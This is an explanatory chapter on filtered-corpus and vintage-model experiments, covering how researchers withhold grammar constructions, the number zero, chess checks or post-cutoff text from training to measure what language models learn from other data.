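Researchers can remove a task from a corpus and train a model on what remains. They then don't have to guess what the corpus contained, as they would when testing an existing model on new or secret questions. If they also train an otherwise identical model on the full corpus, the difference in scores shows what the removed material contributed. Researchers have done this by retraining CLIP without images similar to the test images, and small versions of PaLM without translations.

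Training a model on a corpus with the task left out gives stronger evidence about unseen tasks than any other method. This model and one trained with the task included are evaluated on the same test, so a difference between them can't come from easier questions, as it could in many of the comparisons described earlier. However, the evidence is weaker if the filter misses any form of the task.

### Removing one grammatical construction

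The name *filtered-corpus training* comes from grammar experiments by Abhinav Patil, Jaap Jumelet and colleagues, which form a chapter of Jumelet's thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024). They tested models on sentence pairs such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. To pass reliably, it must match the verb with "sketch" rather than the nearer word "lights".

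1. They took about 3 million sentences from the English Wikipedia.
2. They used an automatic parser to find and delete every sentence whose subject contains a phrase like "of lights". This removed 18.5% of the sentences.
3. They cut the filtered and unfiltered corpora to the same number of sentences.
4. They trained new models from scratch on each corpus.
5. They compared the models' accuracy on the test pairs.

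A model trained on the filtered corpus could still infer the answer, because the corpus contains verbs that agree with simple subjects, and phrases like "a sketch of lights" in other positions, as in "She drew a sketch of lights".

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues built 15 such filters and trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with about 67 million parameters. On the constructions missing from the training corpus, accuracy fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points for transformers and 5.4 for LSTMs. The transformers still got 68.8% of these pairs right, down from about 73.4%, so they kept roughly four-fifths of their advantage over guessing.

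Some filters caused much larger losses than average. When one removed sentences like "Only students have ever complained", where "only" makes it possible to use "ever", transformers lost 29 points and LSTMs lost 7. When another removed sentences with modified subjects, LSTMs lost 23 points and transformers lost 8.

The filters recognised between 92% and 100% of the test sentences they targeted, which suggests that they missed few simple examples in the corpus. They may have missed more of Wikipedia's longer sentences, which are harder to parse. Some filters were narrow by design. The filter for matching "this" or "these" to a noun removed only the nouns used in the test. The models could still learn the rule from the many examples with other nouns, so the test shows only whether a model can extend the rule to new words.

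### What the remaining sentences teach

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for the sentences that make up for the missing ones. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence affects a particular behaviour of a trained model. For each of the same 15 constructions, they excluded every sentence that matched the filter and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the models without these sentences. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

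One of the influential sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". It helped with a test of choosing between "themselves" and "itself" in sentences where a relative clause follows the subject. The ESPN sentence has no relative clause, but it gives practice in matching a reflexive pronoun to its subject, one of the skills the test requires.

Dai and colleagues didn't check how many direct examples remained after filtering, and any that remained could account for part of the loss. The losses also tended to be largest for constructions that the models had barely learned even from the full corpus. Still, the experiment makes it likely that models succeed on a withheld construction because of what they learn from other material in the corpus, which couldn't all be removed without removing much of English.

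It can be hard to predict what a model will learn from a sentence. In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) asked how learners come to avoid mistakes like "Tom laughed me". One theory is that learners find out the shorter form is wrong from hearing "Tom made me laugh". Wang and colleagues trained models on conversations between children and caregivers after removing sentences like "Tom made me laugh" for one verb at a time. As a control, they removed the same number of other sentences with that verb.

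Models trained without "made me laugh" assigned "laughed me" a lower probability than the control models did, whereas the theory predicted a higher one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from verbs like "boil", which allow both forms, that a verb used in one form is likely to be used in the other. When the researchers removed sentences like "made me laugh" for all verbs, the predicted effect appeared, but weakly. A search of the corpus would have found the "made me laugh" sentences but would not have shown whether they made "laughed me" more or less likely.

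### Arithmetic without zero

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, in *Nothing from Something*, tried to remove a single number.

1. They took an open recreation of GPT-2's training corpus and changed numbers below a million into words, so that "50$" became "fifty dollars".
2. They deleted texts that still contained symbols such as "+" or "=", which left 45% of the documents.
3. They pretrained a model the size of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on these documents.
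4. They trained it further on 10,000 problems with two to four single-digit numbers, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. No problem used zero or had zero as its answer.
5. They tested it on problems with zero, such as 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 and 3 − 3 = 0.

The model didn't generalise to zero, and neither did a model without pretraining or one pretrained on unfiltered text. Test accuracy showed no sign of improving over 50,000 training steps.

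When the researchers included zero in 64 of the 10,000 problems, the pretrained model's accuracy on the test rose above 60%. With 1,024 such problems, it exceeded 90%. On average, pretraining reduced the number of these problems needed to reach the same accuracy by 48.5% (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 55.9%).

Some traces of zero remained in the training data. The text kept dates and times in common formats, many of which contain the digit, and the filter didn't target words such as "nothing". The arithmetic problems included answers such as 10 and 20, so the digit 0 made up 2.5% of the tokens that the model learned to predict. The training data therefore contained the symbol, and probably the idea in words, but not zero as a number to add or subtract.

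Some of these traces may have made the test harder. In the arithmetic training data, 0 appeared only as the second digit of an answer. A model that learned this pattern would avoid starting an answer with 0 and get 3 − 3 wrong. The published accuracy combines such problems with ones like 2 + 6 + 0, whose answer does not start with 0.

The researchers also withheld each of the other digits in turn. Models generalised best to digits in the middle of the range, while zero and nine were the hardest. When they repeated the experiment in base 8, zero and seven were the hardest. The difficulty therefore isn't specific to the concept of zero, although the paper describes zero as a special case. In the model's internal representations, middle digits resembled more of the other digits than end digits did, so the model may have filled in the missing digit from its neighbours.

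Two open models with a billion parameters also failed. They had seen ordinary arithmetic in pretraining, so the researchers gave them new tokens for the digits and signs. None of the tests let a model write out its reasoning before answering, which often helps with arithmetic.

### Chess without check

In chess, a program can test exactly whether the training data contains a task. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on records of online games after removing every game that contained a check. A check is an attack on the king, and the player must respond on the next move by moving the king, capturing the attacker or blocking the attack. They replayed the training games and confirmed that no position had a king in check. They then gave the models other games up to the first check and examined the probabilities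 the models assigned to the possible next moves.

The models that had never seen a check ranked the player's actual move highest among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. This measure compares only legal replies and ignores the probability that a model gives to illegal moves, so it does not show that the models could handle check almost perfectly.

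After a check by a knight, the smallest model (9.7 million parameters) assigned only 57% of its probability to legal moves. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, legal moves received 39%. The model often picked out the best legal reply, perhaps because that move would have been sensible even without the check, but it hadn't fully learned that it had to deal with the check.

A stricter test used pairs of boards and two candidate moves for the same piece, one legal only on the first board and the other only on the second. A model that ignores the rest of the board will prefer the same move both times, so it can't get both right. Models trained without checks chose correctly on both boards in 65% of pairs at 9.7 million parameters and 78% at 163 million, compared with 93% to 97% for fully trained models.

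The models had therefore learned something about the king's safety from other positions, probably because a king may never move to an attacked square, even when it isn't in check. In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal trained models without having them predict moves in positions where a move could expose the king. This reduced the estimated contribution of the rest of the corpus by 63%, whereas doing the same for random positions reduced it by at most 33%.

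What a chess player regards as one task may be several for a model. Marosi and Antal trained the smallest model further on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked. Its probability of a legal move rose from 57% to 90% on new knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% where blocking was the only option. A claim that a model has or hasn't seen "replying to check" would therefore be too broad. (Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and the blocking test had only 92 positions.)

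### Removing the text or only the targets

Marosi and Antal also tried a milder form of filtering. In ordinary training, the model learns to predict each token, which then becomes part of the input for predicting later ones. They didn't train the model to predict the replies to be checked, but kept those replies in the input. A task withheld this way is still visible during development, so the test isn't strictly zero-shot.

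The models seem to have learned little about making the replies from seeing them. A 64-million-parameter model trained this way assigned 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king weren't in check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

The effect was even stronger for molecules. SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, represents a ring by putting the same digit after the two atoms that join to close it. For example, C1CCCCC1 is a ring of six carbon atoms. Marosi and Antal excluded only the closing digits from the targets. Where a ring should have closed, the model typically wrote another atom and gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. After they restored these targets, two training updates raised the probability to 0.36.

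This fast recovery suggests the model was already tracking open rings but hadn't learned to write the digit that closes them. A model can therefore score near zero on a test even when it has learned most of the skill being tested.

Marosi and Antal separate what a skill's own examples contribute from what the other training data contributes, using the relation

odds(*f*) = *f* · odds(1) + (1 − *f*) · odds(0).

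Here *f* is the share of the skill's targets kept in training. For chess, the odds are the probability of a legal reply divided by the probability of a move that leaves the king attacked. The relation requires that the models predict everything else equally well. Suppose the odds in some position are 9 to 1 for a model trained on all of these targets and 1 to 1 for a model trained on none. A model trained on 10% of them should then have odds of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance of a legal reply. The relation matched the chess models closely without any fitted parameter, but it was much less accurate for most of the other skills tested.

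Skills have also been withheld from models with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, the text still stated the capitals of countries, but the models weren't trained to predict them. Once the capitals were restored as prediction targets at the end of training, two models reached a set level of accuracy with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens that a model starting from scratch needed. One of the two needed 12 times as many tokens to learn a shuffled list of capitals as to learn the real one, so it had evidently learned some of the real pairs just from having them in its input.

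Another experiment removed documents containing Rust, a programming language, until only 3% of the usual amount remained. The filtered model's Rust programs compiled 18% of the time, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model's. After the missing documents were restored, the filtered model made up half of its deficit in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. That figure excludes the Rust that had passed the filter. With it included, the filtered model had trained on 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered one.

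A filter that misses a few examples can leave a model much better prepared for the task than a filter that misses none. In chess, models that had trained on 3% of the replies to check needed a quarter as much training to learn the rest. The 64 problems with zero had a similarly large effect. This is a serious problem for filtering ordinary text, where a task can appear in words the filter doesn't recognise.

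### Models trained only on old text

Training only on text written before a certain date excludes everything invented later, so there is no need to recognise each task. Researchers call a model trained this way a *vintage model*. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

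One experiment used vintage models to test whether a model can learn programming without having read about digital computers. The models had 100 attempts at each of the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, described earlier, and each prompt included randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Because of these examples, the test was not zero-shot in the loose sense. It came much closer to the strict sense, because Python was presumably absent from pretraining, whereas the usual corpus contains thousands of examples.

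The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, although they improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to a program in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. This could reflect some understanding of how to reverse an operation, but the model had 100 attempts, so it could also have been luck.

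Levine and colleagues also compared Talkie with a "modern twin", a model of the same design trained with the same amount of computing power, but on web pages. Talkie performed similarly on core tests of language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that wouldn't have made sense in 1930 roughly halved the knowledge gap.

The rest of the gap isn't necessarily due to missing exposure, because the twins also differ in text quality. Old books have to be scanned, and the software that turns the scans into text makes many errors. In a controlled experiment, models trained on such text used computing power only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

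### Leaks from after the cutoff

Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as free of contamination by construction, but they report that their own model, Talkie, has leaks. It can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues point out that it can also name the US president of 1936. Levine and colleagues attribute this ability to an earlier version with 7 billion parameters. The published answer also lists laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed, such as the Agricultural Adjustment Act. His name alone could have been a good guess, since he was already governor of New York in 1930, but the laws are much harder to guess.

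Luo and colleagues tried to prevent such leaks in their model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from books in Harvard's libraries. They removed library stamps, web addresses and notes by later editors, and built a new tokeniser from the old text so that the model's vocabulary wouldn't come from modern writing.

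To check the result, they measured how surprising the model found descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The measure is

bits per byte = NLL / (ln 2 · *n*),

where NLL is the sum of −ln *p* over the tokens of a description, *p* is the probability that the model gives each token, and *n* is the description's length in bytes. If the sum is 83 for a description of 100 bytes, the result is 83 / (0.693 × 100), or about 1.2 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes makes it possible to compare models that split text into tokens differently.

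This number rose around the cutoff for TypewriterLM and other vintage models and stayed higher for later events, while it stayed roughly flat for Llama 3.1, a modern model. The corpus therefore contained much less about later events, but an average over a decade can't reveal a few leaked documents.

Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about each event. A strict score required the correct year and some information that wasn't in the question, while a relaxed score didn't require the year. The table shows the percentage of events that each model recalled.

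| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (1930), post-trained | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM (1913), post-trained | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Low scores on events after the cutoff are weak evidence that a corpus is clean, because a vintage model that knows little will score low even if its corpus is contaminated. TypewriterLM gave strictly correct answers about only 6% of the events that its corpus should cover, so the corpus could also contain many later events that the model can't recall. Talkie's strict score was zero despite its known leaks about Roosevelt and the war.

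Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the same mistake. The library's date for a journal or other series can be the year the series began, so a volume printed in the 1960s could pass the filter if the first volume had appeared before 1913.

### A corpus without reliable dates

The problem is worse for old Chinese texts, because the main open collections don't record when a book was written. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model only on Chinese texts from before 1840. Liu initially dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This rule placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century, because Liang is also the name of a dynasty.

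The resulting corpus contained very little from after 1644, though some scattered material dated from as late as the twentieth century. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the reign current in 1840, its most likely continuation was the next reign, which began in 1851.

For the second attempt, Liu had a modern language model classify most of the books from their titles, categories and opening lines, then deleted paragraphs that contained later reign names, modern scholars' names or other signs of a late date. The final corpus had 12,262 books and 1.28 billion characters. A search for these signs found almost none left, but that confirmed only that the filter had run. A second search, using signs of a late date that the filter didn't cover, found prefaces from the 1840s, 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924, and at least four whole books that were probably too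 recent.

Liu tested the final 983-million-parameter model on histories compiled after 1840 and divided its prediction error on each passage by that of a modern model. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for passages about events after 1840 as for those about events up to 1820, but it hardly changed for other modern models. The increase began in the 1820s because the court records that make up much of the training corpus's later material end in 1820. Adding later court records and some other late books to a smaller model's corpus reduced that model's figure from 1.33 to 1.16.

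The test results therefore reflect what the corpus covers, but the test detects leaks poorly. None of Liu's tests of the model revealed the late material that the second search had found in the corpus. Even researchers who choose every book can't reliably check whether their filter worked by testing the finished model.

### Modern post-training and modern questions

A vintage base model only continues text, so its developers have to teach it to answer questions, and this can introduce modern knowledge. To teach Talkie, Levine and colleagues first used examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They report that the 7-billion-parameter version spoke in "listicles", the numbered lists common in web articles, after this stage.

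Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing only answers made up of words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the". Modern models still wrote some of the questions and filtered the examples for quality, so the selection reflects modern preferences. For claims about unseen tasks, testing the base model is safer, as long as the prompt can supply the test's instructions.

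The wording of a test can also make a vintage model look less capable than it is. Luo and colleagues took questions about familiar activities, such as cooking and fishing, from the common-sense benchmark HellaSwag and had Claude rewrite some of them in the style of the 1800s. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Modern wording | Old-fashioned wording |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.2 | 40.0 |
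| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| Talkie | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 | 54.0 |

The rewritten questions are a smaller set, so they may differ in difficulty, but that can't easily explain why two of the vintage models improved significantly while both modern models got worse. The same effect puts modern models at a disadvantage on *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark about the past. When it scores models by the probability they assign to each answer, modern models can do worse than chance, because they assign a lower probability to authentic old prose than to a wrong answer in modern English.

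Modern researchers choose the tests, so the questions can also leak information that the corpus doesn't contain, as they can with forecasts of past events. Levine and colleagues suggest asking vintage models to come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. Whoever writes that prompt knows the answer and has picked an idea that turned out to work. Even a neutral question about machines that rise straight into the air would point the model towards an answer that inventors in 1930 had to find among many failures.

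The Python test is less vulnerable to this because the problems already existed, the researchers picked the examples at random, and running a program shows whether it works. The researchers chose a network design that decades of modern research had shown to be effective, but the modern models had the same advantage.

### Whether small models are a guide to large ones

Most of these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. The grammar models had about 67 million parameters, the largest chess model trained without checks had 163 million, and even Talkie has only 13 billion. Training many versions of a model takes a lot of computing time. For example, Dai and colleagues needed about 5,700 GPU hours to verify their results with 270 small models.

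If a small model succeeds at a task, a larger model trained in the same way will usually do at least as well, but a small model's failure is weak evidence that a large one would fail. In the test with paired chess boards, for instance, accuracy on withheld checks rose with model size.

The gap between models with and without exposure to a task can grow as the models improve. In the chess experiments that withheld only the targets, odds(0) fell from about 13% of odds(1) early in training to about 1.4% later. The models without the targets improved at chess in general, but those with them improved far more at replying to check. Marosi and Antal also cite an experiment by Rathi and Radford in which filtering out medical text became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. But removing translations from PaLM's corpus mattered less for the larger model. The effect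 of size seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on how researchers measure the loss.

Small models may still help predict what a larger one would lose. Marosi and Antal trained models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters on web text while withholding some of the targets for six skills. From the results, they predicted how much later these skills would appear in models with 7 billion parameters. They measured the delay by how well a model must predict other text before it reaches a given level of skill, and their predictions had an average error of 0.058 nats per token. A developer could use the same approach to estimate how much a large model's score on a task depends on exposure, without training it twice. That would first require evidence that the predictions hold for models much larger than 7 billion parameters and for tasks less clearly defined than naming capitals or closing brackets.
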